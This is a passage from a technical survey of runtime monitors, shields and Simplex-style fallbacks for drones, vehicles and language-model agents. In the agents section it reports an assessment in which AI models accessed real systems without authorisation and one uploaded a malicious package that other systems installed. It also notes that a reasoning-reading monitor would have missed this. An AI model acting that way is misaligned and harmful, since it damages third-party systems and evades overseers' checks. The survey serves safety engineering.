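In strong noise, the image monitor rejects every image, which is reasonable because the network is nearly always wrong. The internal monitor accepts almost all the errors. It depends on the same calculations that the noise has disturbed, so it can fail together with the network. In fog, the image monitor catches nearly every error, but only by rejecting about 95% of the images. Neither monitor detects frosted blur, probably because the blur leaves the four simple image properties within their usual range.

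The study used deliberately simple monitors, and better ones exist, but the team concludes that the monitors it tested reject too many good images for safety-critical use. Anyone judging such a monitor should ask for the error rate among accepted images under realistic conditions, because a high detection rate for artificial fog does not provide it.

### Conditions over a network's internal representation

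A program can evaluate a height limit such as $h \le 3$ directly, but someone has to turn "nobody is below the drone" into a similar comparison before a monitor can check it. The usual solution is to train another network to recognise the concept, but that network makes errors too. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, instead compare the current image with reference images that show the concept.

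They use a pretrained network that converts every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. Let $z$ be the embedding of the current image and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ those of the reference images. The basic condition is

$$\min_i\, \lVert z - z_i \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

so it holds if the current image is close enough to at least one reference. The logic then combines such conditions with the usual operators, "always", "eventually" and "until".

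In one example, the reference images show an object that a robot has not yet grasped, and the threshold $\varepsilon$ is 0.409. The distances in four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the threshold, so "the object is always ungrasped" fails at that image, where the robot has in fact grasped the object. The margin from signal temporal logic can also be computed here. It is about −0.02, but distances between embeddings have no physical unit.

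The threshold $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance at which the monitor still reports that the condition holds. Kapoor and colleagues set it either by balancing false and missed reports or by conformal prediction. In the conformal method, they take recorded runs in which they know when the condition held. They find the largest distance at any such moment in each run, then set $\varepsilon$ to a high-ranking value among these distances. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the monitor will, with a chosen probability such as 90%, recognise the condition at every moment when it holds.

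That guarantee limits only one kind of error, which may be the wrong one for a precondition. If the drone's reference images show clear lawns, the guarantee means that the monitor will usually recognise a clear lawn. This limits false alarms, but not how often the monitor mistakes a person for a clear lawn. If the reference images instead show people seen from above, and the drone may release only when the current image is far from all of them, the same guarantee limits missed detections. Designers should therefore write the condition in terms of the danger, in this case a person below the drone, rather than the clear lawn.

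Kapoor and colleagues tested a danger condition of this kind on 100 simulated runs of a car that had to keep away from an obstacle. With the conformal threshold, the monitor detected 92% of the moments when the car was too close, and 30% of its danger reports were false. It was correct 96.5% of the time, but a monitor that never reported danger would have been correct about 93% of the time, because the other figures imply that the car was too close only about 7% of the time.

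On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reports that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Two other monitors based on embeddings scored 0.79 and 0.75. All three did badly at sorting coloured blocks, where the new method scored 0.59. On five recordings of real robots, the method scored 0.81 and a general vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored 0.39. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models.

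The monitor also had to recognise the order of the steps in these recordings. It succeeded in four of the five and failed on the one in which different steps had similar embeddings. This is the basic limit of the approach, because no threshold can separate a person lying on the grass from a picnic blanket if the pretrained network gives them nearly the same embedding.

### Shielding an agent that may misread its position

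A conformal method can also produce a set of possible states, which the system can use as it would a set of possible heights. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the task is again to keep an aircraft on a taxiway centreline. Scarbro and colleagues divide the situation into 15 states by combining five positions across the taxiway with three headings. In each state the aircraft can go straight, turn left or turn right.

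A shield is a filter that lets through only safe actions. Scarbro and colleagues first calculate one for an aircraft that always knows its state. It permits an action in state $s$ if the aircraft, behaving as safely as possible afterwards, would have at most a chance $\lambda$ of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within the next few steps. Then they replace the network's single answer with a set of states $\bar{S}$. The method chooses the set so that it contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The combined shield permits only what is safe in every state in the set:

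$$\text{allowed}(\bar{S}) = \bigcap_{s \in \bar{S}} \text{allowed}(s).$$

If the aircraft might be either far to the left and pointing left or close to the left edge and pointing straight ahead, it can turn right, which is safe in both cases. But no action is safe in both cases if it might be either far left and pointing left or far right and pointing right. Scarbro and colleagues call this being stuck, and it corresponds to an inconclusive check in the terms used for heights.

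It is easy to read more into the guarantee than Scarbro and colleagues prove:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The set contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$ | Proved for images from the same distribution as the calibration images |
| The aircraft stays safe over many steps if it always knows its state | Proved, with a limit on the risk, if it starts safe and never gets stuck |
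| Each permitted action is probably safe when perception is imperfect | Not proved |
| The aircraft stays safe over many steps when perception is imperfect | Not proved |

The first claim does not by itself establish the third. Scarbro and colleagues collect the calibration images without the shield, from an aircraft placed at random. Once the shield influences the steering, the aircraft visits some places more often than others, so the images no longer come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but leave to future work whether this establishes the third claim. Even if it does, the claim would be optimistic, because it assumes perfect perception after the current action.

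The proved limit for perfect perception is weak as well. Over $n$ steps, the risk is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and 30 steps, this is 96%. Scarbro and colleagues show that the formula cannot be improved in general, because some systems reach the value it gives. To keep the risk over 30 steps below one in a thousand, a designer would need a $\lambda$ of about one in 30,000.

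The experiment used 5,500 images from a small simulated robot on a taxiway, with 15% of them set aside for calibration. A model checker then calculated the robot's chances of failing and of getting stuck over up to 30 steps, using a probabilistic model of the network's perception built from its measured errors. Raising the coverage $1-\alpha$ from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures, but mainly because larger sets left the robot stuck more often. At 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than one with an ordinary shield, but at higher coverage it completed fewer.

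With 95% coverage per image, up to 1.5 sets in 30 will, on average, lack the true state. The probabilistic model assumes that perception errors are independent given the state. But an afternoon shadow could concentrate all the errors in one run, where together they are more likely to take the aircraft off the taxiway.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that might search a database, send an email or pay out money. Its observations are the tools' outputs and the messages it receives. It can misread these observations or act on a claim that none of them supports.

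*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools. The monitor records the facts that the trace has established, with the source and time of each. It allows a tool call only if the call's preconditions follow from recorded facts that are still valid.

In their example, an online shop's agent tries to refund order 4821. The trace shows that the customer has logged in and that the order exists, but that the customer has not yet returned the item. A refund requires the return status to be "received", so the monitor blocks the call, and the agent asks about the return instead. A check of the format alone would have allowed the request, because it was correctly formatted, with an order number and an amount.

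Evidence must come from a trusted source, such as the product database, not from what the agent writes. If a customer wants a keyboard with "clicky" switches, a trusted source must have returned the fact that the keyboard has them, even if the agent has already described it that way.

Facts also expire. Suppose an agent finds a free slot in someone's calendar and books a meeting much later in the conversation. The slot may have gone by then. With an illustrative time limit of five minutes, the rule could be

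$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{book} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{changed}\ \mathbf{S}_{[0,5]}\ \mathit{free})\bigr).$$

In words, the agent may book only if a tool reported the slot as free within the last five minutes and no change to the calendar has appeared in the trace since. The time limit is necessary because other people can change the calendar without the monitor receiving a message. It serves the same purpose as the age limit on the drone's laser readings.

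Such a monitor can establish that evidence was present and recent, but not that it was true. If a warehouse worker scans the wrong parcel, the database will report "received" and the monitor will allow the refund. Barke and Murali discuss three further limits:

- The monitor checks only the kinds of event that its designer chose to record. An agent can read an email, leak a password and send a polite reply, and a rule about reading and replying will still pass. It is safer to forbid everything that the rules do not expressly allow.
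- Some conditions have no exact test. Whether food is rotten or a junction is busy may depend on the judgement of another model, which can be wrong.
- The same run can produce different event logs. If one agent hands a file to another, the log might record the first agent's release of the file before or after the second agent's work. A rule that nobody may acquire a file twice without a release in between can pass on one log and fail on the other.

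The essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it gives no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. The approach best suits tasks such as refunds and bookings, where a designer can list the necessary facts in advance. It is harder to apply to an open-ended task such as "fix this program", because nobody knows beforehand which facts each step will need.

An agent may also hold a belief about its environment that nobody has made a precondition for acting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. One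 of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of that model the tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as coming from a real system. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed this incident, because it read the model's written reasoning and accepted the claim that the environment was simulated.

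## What the system does when a check fails or cannot decide

A failed check prevents harm only if the system then does something safe. An agent that cannot confirm a refund can withhold it, and the delivery drone can keep its package. But doing nothing is not a safe response for a moving vehicle, because it would keep moving.

Run-time assurance keeps a verified fallback controller ready to take over. Its best-known form, the Simplex design, consists of the fallback, an unverified controller that does the normal work, a monitor and a switch. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after the unverified controller's next command, and the switch gives the fallback control when that check fails. The unverified controller can be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot.

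*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a student pilot was the unverified controller. In May 2016 the student passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

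The switch has to happen while the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that obey the limits now from the safe set, the states from which a given controller will obey them forever. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, with speed $v$ and braking $a$, the safe set is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains how the monitor keeps the system in this set. At every step, the monitor computes the possible outcomes of running the unverified controller for one more interval and then switching to the fallback. If any outcome is unsafe, the fallback takes over immediately. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, provided that the monitor and the fallback work correctly.

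### How early the switch must come

A vehicle at 5 m/s that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 5 m to stop. But a switch at 5 m comes too late, because the vehicle travels on before the brakes act. Suppose the monitor reads the distance every 0.1 seconds and requires two failed readings in a row, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the distance falls below the threshold just after a reading. The second failed reading then comes 0.2 seconds later and the brakes act after 0.4 seconds, by which time the vehicle has travelled 2 m. The measured distance may also be 0.3 m too long. With $n$ failed readings required, $T$ seconds between readings, a brake delay $t_b$ and a measurement error $e$, the switch must come by

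$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\,(nT + t_b) + e = 5 + 2 + 0.3 = 7.3 \text{ m}.$$

| Speed | Time between readings | Failed readings required | Switch by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.1 s | 1 | 6.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 | 7.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.1 s | 3 | 7.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.02 s | 3 | 6.6 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 | 11.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.1 s | 2 | 24.3 m |

Waiting for three failed readings at 50 readings a second takes less time than waiting for one at 10 a second. But readings so close together are more likely to share the same error, so waiting for three may filter out less noise.

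The formula assumes that the speed stays constant until the brakes act. Designers can't count on that, because nobody has verified the controller. If the controller can accelerate the vehicle at 2 m/s² during those 0.4 seconds, the speed reaches 5.8 m/s and the threshold rises from 7.3 to 9.2 m.

A switch can also come too early. In a 1995 study for Auto GCAS, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the developers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

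### Proofs about the switch

NASA researchers have proved a general theorem about this design with a theorem prover. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, let $S$ be the safety property, $M$ the condition that the monitor checks and $G$ a handover condition that the designer chooses. $S$ holds in every run if the designer can prove three things:

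1. At the start, $S$ holds, and so does $M$ or $G$.
2. If the unverified controller runs from a safe state, under the monitor, $S$ still holds afterwards, and if $M$ has failed then $G$ holds.
3. If the fallback starts when $G$ holds, $S$ holds for as long as it runs.

The time between checks, $\tau$, matters in step 2. In one of their examples, a drone meets another aircraft head-on, and the fallback accelerates sideways at $A$ until the two are $D$ metres apart laterally. This takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds. Each aircraft flies at no more than $V_{\max}$, so the drone may continue under the unverified controller only while the gap ahead is more than

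$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2D/A}\right).$$

With $D$ = 20 m, $A$ = 2.5 m/s², $V_{\max}$ = 10 m/s and a check every 0.1 seconds, the distance is 102 m. Each additional 0.1 seconds between checks adds 2 m.

The proofs also set upper limits on $\tau$. In this example, $\tau$ must be less than $\sqrt{2D/A}$, or 4 seconds. In another example, a drone follows a leader, both fly at speeds between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and the follower brakes at $A$. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found they had to require $\tau \le (V_{\max} - V_{\min})/A$. For speeds between 5 and 10 m/s and braking of 2.5 m/s², this allows up to 2 seconds. These limits are only conditions of the proofs, not recommended sampling rates.

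Engineers should not use the follower's switching distance as printed in the paper, because the formula requires a shorter gap when checks are less frequent, even though the follower can close more of the gap between them. These examples also leave out measurement error, so a designer has to add it, as in the braking calculation.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots around a similar theorem. The programmer supplies both controllers, a safe set, a smaller "safer" set and the period $\Delta$ at which the monitor runs. The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the safe set if the module is "well-formed". For safety, this requires that:

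- both controllers run at least once every $\Delta$ and control the same outputs;
- the fallback, started anywhere in the safe set, never leaves it;
- no commands whatsoever can take the robot from the safer set out of the safe set within $2\Delta$.

The monitor switches to the fallback as soon as any commands could take the robot out of the safe set within $2\Delta$. One $\Delta$ covers the wait until the next check, and the other covers the wait until the fallback next runs.

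In a drone test, the unverified controller completed a short course in 10 seconds but could cause collisions. The fallback alone took 24 seconds, and the two combined took 14. Desai and colleagues then ran 104 hours of simulated flight, during which the fallbacks took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

But the drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. If these crashes are additional to the 109 successes, the fallback ran too late after about a quarter of the switches. The theorem assumes that the fallback runs on time, so these crashes do not contradict it. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left that for future work.

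### Giving control back

When a measured value is near the threshold, noise alone can make the check alternate between passing and failing. A vehicle with a single threshold might then brake and release several times a second, which wears out the brakes and jolts the passengers.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter threshold for giving control back than for taking it away. If the vehicle's readings can be off by 0.3 m in either direction, two readings of the same distance can differ by 0.6 m. A vehicle that switches to the fallback at 7.3 m should therefore not switch back until the reading is above 7.9 m, if its speed is unchanged. SOTER's safer set has the same purpose. Desai and colleagues also require the fallback to reach that set eventually. Without this requirement, the robot would still be safe but might never resume its mission.

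Designers can also require the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time. They must not set a minimum for the unverified controller, because requiring it to keep control for at least one second would increase the switching distance by up to 5 m at 5 m/s.

If the system switched to the fallback because a sensor might be broken, good readings alone may not justify switching back. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate release condition holds, such as a human operator's approval.

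Some systems avoid the abrupt switch by using a filter that changes the unverified controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues consider such filters smooth. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) disagree because the filter's constraints can turn on and off rapidly near the boundary.

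### When the verdict is inconclusive

Designers have to choose the response to an inconclusive verdict in advance:

| Response | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The system can stay safely as it is | Inaction causes harm |
| Wait | The doubt will pass | The error is constant or time is short |
| Gather more data | Another sensor or viewpoint can settle the question | The new data share the same error |
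| Slow down | The required distance shrinks with speed | The system must keep its speed |
| Ask a person | Someone can answer in time | Many systems ask at once |

For the drone, a small movement is often better than any of these. If its sensors put it between 2.5 and 3.1 m, waiting may not help, because the laser's bias will remain. If it descends by half a metre, it is between 2.0 and 2.6 m, and after another second the check can pass. The sensors are no more accurate, but the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the result of the check.

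Any wait also needs a limit. In SOTER's battery module, the monitor takes the remaining charge and subtracts the most the drone could use within $2\Delta$. If the result is less than a landing needs, the fallback lands the drone. A delivery drone that waits for a better height reading needs the same kind of rule, and must also keep enough charge to fly home with the package.

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Collins Aerospace system for taxiing aircraft that can slow the aircraft as well as stop it. A neural network estimates the centreline's position from camera images. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways error from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system uses the estimate with the highest confidence. It predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop, then commands "normal",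 "slow" or "halt". Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which reduces unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer shows individual runs, including one in which a network trained only on morning images has to steer in the afternoon, but gives no rates of false alarms or missed detections.

Slowing reduces the uncertainty only if useful data arrive in the meantime. The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, so its error grows with time. If no other monitor is available, a slower aircraft has a larger position error when it reaches the next turn. HAKUTO-R had the same problem when it relied on prediction after rejecting its altimeter. Slowing also has to start early, because braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s at 2.5 m/s² takes 3.75 m, three-quarters of the distance for a full stop.

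People can often interpret a scene that the software cannot, but asking them for help worked badly during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes asked for human confirmation first. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays contributed to congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams. A comment published by Stanford CIS notes that some of the taxis blocked one another, so the order in which staff freed them could matter.

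The blackout was a common-cause fault because it led many cars to ask for help at once. Suppose 500 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes a minute. On average, about eight questions are open at once. If a blackout makes every car ask every five minutes, staff would have to handle an average of 100 at once. Designers therefore also have to decide what a car does when nobody answers.

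### When refusing is the dangerous option

In road vehicles, a fallback usually ends in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard definition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. It also notes that this condition is not a safe state if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted level.

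*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused harm or disruption. In Austin, a driverless car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle. In San Francisco, about ten driverless taxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and could not clear the road. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how often stopping prevented a crash, but it shows that a fallback designed only to avoid collisions can cause other kinds of harm.

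Continuing to move can be wrong too. In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which hit the person. According to the recall report that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA published, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged the person forward. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after many collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

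A simple calculation helps to decide when a system should refuse. Let $p$ be the probability that the precondition is false, $H_a$ the harm from acting when it is false and $H_r$ the harm from refusing when it is true. Acting causes less expected harm if

$$p\,H_a < (1-p)\,H_r, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{H_r}{H_a + H_r}.$$

If a wrong release is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless refusal, the drone should release only if $p$, the probability that release is wrong, is below about 0.1%. When the Airbus landed at Warsaw, the harm of needlessly withholding the spoilers, $H_r$, grew every second as the runway ran out, so a fixed requirement for strong evidence became steadily harder to justify.

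*Automated vehicles* (2026) observes that plans often end once the vehicle has stopped, although a stop on the shoulder may become unsafe when traffic changes. The vehicle may then have to move to a better place, and someone has to decide whether it can.

### Letting the monitor use the unverified component's output

A cautious monitor causes many needless stops, and it could avoid some of them by using information from the unverified component. Designers normally forbid this because a fault in that component could then cause errors in the monitor too. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out in *Synergistic Simplex* when using this information is acceptable.

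Bansal and colleagues' monitor checks a neural network that detects obstacles for a car. The monitor uses a conventional lidar algorithm that is guaranteed to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and it brakes the car if the network has missed one. Without lane information, the monitor also brakes for obstacles beside the car's path, so Bansal and colleagues let it use the lanes that the unverified software detects.

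They draw a graph of which software functions depend on which. Whether the monitor may use an output depends on where its source lies relative to the obstacle detector:

| Source of the output | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither function depends on the other | yes | A fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach the monitor through it |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | no | One fault could make both the detector and the monitor fail |
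| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | no | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

With an independent source, the system still handles every case in which only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails as well, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane fault leads to an unsafe command 20% of the time, an uncaught obstacle fault does so 90% of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor half the time. When both faults are present, the chance of an unsafe command is 92% without a monitor, 20% with the old monitor and 56% with the new one.

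This definition of independence rules out a path from one function to the other, but not a common source of error. In the experiment, one driving model detected lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a dirty lens could affect both. Bansal and colleagues assume that the lane detection is correct, that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move.

Each design went through 10 simulated runs per scenario, with artificial faults that made the car ignore an obstacle. With the obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in every run without a monitor and in none with either monitor. With the obstacle near its lane, the car completed the route in 10% of runs with the old monitor and 70% with the new one. No car crashed in that scenario, even without a monitor, so it measures only the reduction in needless stops.

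When the monitor rejects a command, it can also send the planner the constraint that the command violated. The fallback then takes over only if the planner's second attempt also fails the check. In a separate simulator, this feedback let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, but it worked only when the planner reacted before the car reached the braking zone. At 5 m/s, a second attempt adds 1 m to the switching distance for every 0.2 seconds it takes.

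### When the fallback itself is not safe

All these designs assume that the fallback works from every state in the safe set, but a fallback that engineers verified on a dry road may fail on a wet one. If braking deceleration drops from 2.5 to 1.25 m/s², the vehicle in the timing example needs 10 m to stop, so switching to the fallback at 7.3 m cannot prevent a collision.

Jäger and colleagues give the system several fallbacks. They calculate in advance where each one is safe under different conditions, and the monitor selects the results that match the current conditions while the system runs. On their robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, less than a tenth of the control period. But the monitor still has to identify the conditions correctly. If it classifies a wet road as dry, it will select the wrong results.

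*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance. The system instead checks at run time whether the fallback's commands would be safe, and the paper proves that the design stays safe even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands. Jäger and colleagues warn that such checks can take too long on a small onboard computer.

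The fallback and the monitor may depend on the same faulty sensors as the unverified controller. Most work on such safety controllers assumes that the true state is known, as van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) note in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They instead surround the estimate with an envelope that contains the true state, and require the whole envelope to stay safe under the fallback. They prove that a safe command then always exists, even with limited brakes or motors. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) finds that a suitable controller keeps the system in its original safe set if the estimation error is small. If the error is larger, the controller is guaranteed only to keep the system in a larger set, which includes states outside the original limits.

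These results cover noise within a known bound, but not larger errors, such as a lidar wrongly reporting the ground at 60 m. SOTER assumes that the state estimates are accurate within bounds, and Synergistic Simplex assumes that no sensor fails, so neither resolves the objection. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore says the safety case should cover everything the controllers and the monitor share, including sensors, power, processors and timing.

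Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, because with a wrong attitude reading it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. That is reasonable when a trained pilot is normally in control. A driverless vehicle has no pilot, so it needs a fallback that works with the remaining sensors. The best fallbacks need very little information. Keeping the hook closed requires no height reading, and braking in a straight line requires much less information than steering to the roadside. Landing a drone is harder because it requires locating the ground.

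## Building the checker and showing that it is correct

Every design that hands control to a fallback relies on a monitor that works. Engineers usually generate the monitor's code from the formal condition instead of writing it by hand, so they have to trust both the condition and the generator.

### From a formula to a running monitor

Ulus (2019), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks*, gives each part of a formula its own small piece of memory. With every new reading, the monitor updates the parts in order, from the simplest comparisons up to the whole formula. A past-time operator without a time limit needs only one stored bit. Let $v_k$ be that bit after reading $k$, and let $\varphi_k$ and $\psi_k$ be the truth values of the conditions at that reading. The updates are

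$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{O}\,\varphi \text{ (once)}: &\quad v_k = \varphi_k \lor v_{k-1}\\
\mathbf{H}\,\varphi \text{ (historically)}: &\quad v_k = \varphi_k \land v_{k-1}\\
\varphi\,\mathbf{S}\,\psi \text{ (since)}: &\quad v_k = \psi_k \lor (\varphi_k \land v_{k-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The bit for "historically" has to start as true. Ulus's general rule starts every bit as false, but "historically" could then never become true, and the drone would always refuse to act. Starting the bit for "once" as true would be a much worse mistake, because the monitor would then report a self-test that never took place.

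To check that a condition held "for the whole of the last second", the monitor must store more than one bit. Ulus's method marks the future readings at which the condition is already certain to fail. For $\mathbf{H}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, if $\varphi$ is false at reading $k$, the monitor marks readings $k+a$ to $k+b$. The condition holds at a reading exactly when that reading is unmarked.

To keep the example short, suppose the drone's condition covers only the current laser reading and the three before it. The check accepts readings from 0.4 to 2.6 m, which allows for laser error and movement between readings.

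| Reading | Height | In range? | Readings now marked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 m | no | 0 to 3 | refuse |
| 1 | 2.5 m | yes | 1 to 3 | refuse |
| 2 | 2.7 m | no | 2 to 5 | refuse |
| 3 | 2.4 m | yes | 3 to 5 | refuse |
| 4 | 2.3 m | yes | 4 and 5 | refuse |
| 5 | 2.2 m | yes | 5 | refuse |
| 6 | 2.2 m | yes | none | permit |

For the full second, a bad reading marks itself and the next ten. The marks always form one unbroken block starting at the present, so the monitor stores only where the block ends. For each reading, it does a range test and one comparison with that stored number.

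The method needs two changes when it is used to check a safety precondition. It starts with no readings marked, so engineers should mark readings 0 to 9 in advance to make the monitor wait for a full second of data after a restart. The method also counts readings rather than seconds, so if the laser sends nothing for five seconds, it treats the readings before and after the gap as consecutive. A timer should therefore run the update every tenth of a second, and the update should treat a missing reading as out of range.

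### Memory and time limits

A window that ends in the past can need more memory. For example, if the readings alternate between good and bad, the marks for the condition "the height was in range exactly one second ago" form separate blocks, and the monitor has to store each one. Demir and Ulus (2026), in *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring*, show that a condition looking back $b$ steps needs at most about $b/2$ blocks. That is 5 blocks for one second of the drone's readings and 18,000 for an hour. The limit depends on the formula, not the length of the flight, so their monitor can reserve all its memory at the start.

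When several formulas share a part, their tool also evaluates that part only once. On a laptop processor, it checked 30 conditions over a million steps in 0.71 seconds, or 0.7 microseconds per step for all 30. The drone would need 28 hours to produce that many laser readings. But 0.7 microseconds is an average, and a flight computer needs a limit on how long the slowest step can take.

Engineers have to know these limits before the flight because a monitor that runs out of memory in the air may crash or give its verdict late. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) shows that limiting memory requires a minimum time between readings as well as a finite time window. Without that minimum, any number of readings could arrive within one second.

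Some conditions need unlimited memory however the engineer writes the monitor. For example, to check that no message number ever repeats, the monitor must store every number so far if the numbers can arrive in any order. Requiring each number to be larger than the last needs only one stored number and is usually close enough to what the designer wanted. Copilot, the NASA framework that generates monitors in C, avoids the problem by rejecting any specification that depends on future values or on an unlimited history (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*).

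### Is the specification what the designers meant?

A working algorithm is only part of what a reviewer needs to see. There are four separate claims to support:

| Claim | How it could fail on the drone | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The specification says what the designers meant | It permits a release after a restart at 20 m | Proofs about the specification, replay of recorded flights |
| The code matches the specification | The generator mistranslates an operator | Verified compiler, proof for each program, second monitor |
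| The monitor does not disturb the drone | It delays the flight controller | Separate hardware, timing analysis |
| The monitor reads the data that the drone acts on | It gets height above sea level, not above ground | Checks of the data mapping, tests on the real hardware |

Engineers can check the specification by proving simple facts that should follow from it. Goodloe describes this for a rule on how two aircraft should manoeuvre to stay apart. One theorem shows that the rule gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. Another, as printed, lists its conclusion among its premises, so it would be true of any rule. This is presumably a misprint, but it shows that reviewers have to read what a tool has proved, not just count the proofs.

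For the drone, it would be useful to prove that the check permits a release only after at least ten readings, and that replacing a good reading with a bad one never turns a refusal into a permission. Engineers should also find at least one realistic flight on which the check permits a release, because a check that always refuses would satisfy both properties.

Replay tests the specification on real sensor data. Baumeister and colleagues fed recorded flights of DLR's superARTIS helicopter to its monitor at the original speed. The monitor detected all twelve crossings of a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. Even if the crossings were independent, this result is statistically compatible with a detection rate as low as 78%. The crossings also may not have covered every case. The monitor calculates the slope of the flight path as the change in longitude divided by the change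 in latitude, so it needs a special rule for flight due east or west. A replay tests that rule only if the helicopter crossed the fence in one of those directions.

### Does the code match the specification?

Goodloe reports that early versions of Copilot relied on random testing. A tool generated random specifications and compared each compiled monitor with an interpreter, a program that executes the specification directly. The tests found a number of bugs, but random testing covers only the cases it generates.

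A verified compiler gives much more assurance, because its developers prove once that the code it produces always behaves like the source program. Scott and colleagues name Vélus, which compiles the stream language Lustre and is proved correct down to assembly code. Building such a compiler usually takes a team several years.

Scott and colleagues instead built CopilotVerifier, which proves the translation correct for one monitor at a time, and finished it in just under a year. Their example is a thermostat that switches the heating on when the average of the last five temperatures falls below 18 °C and off when it rises above 21 °C. The specification defines an endless sequence of temperatures, but the C program keeps only five of them in a circular buffer, with an index to the oldest. The two correspond if the five values in the buffer, read from the index onwards, equal the five values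 the specification currently uses.

The tool then proves three things:

1. The specification and the program correspond at the start.
2. If they correspond before a step, they still correspond after it, whatever the temperatures are.
3. In every step they trigger the same actions with the same values.

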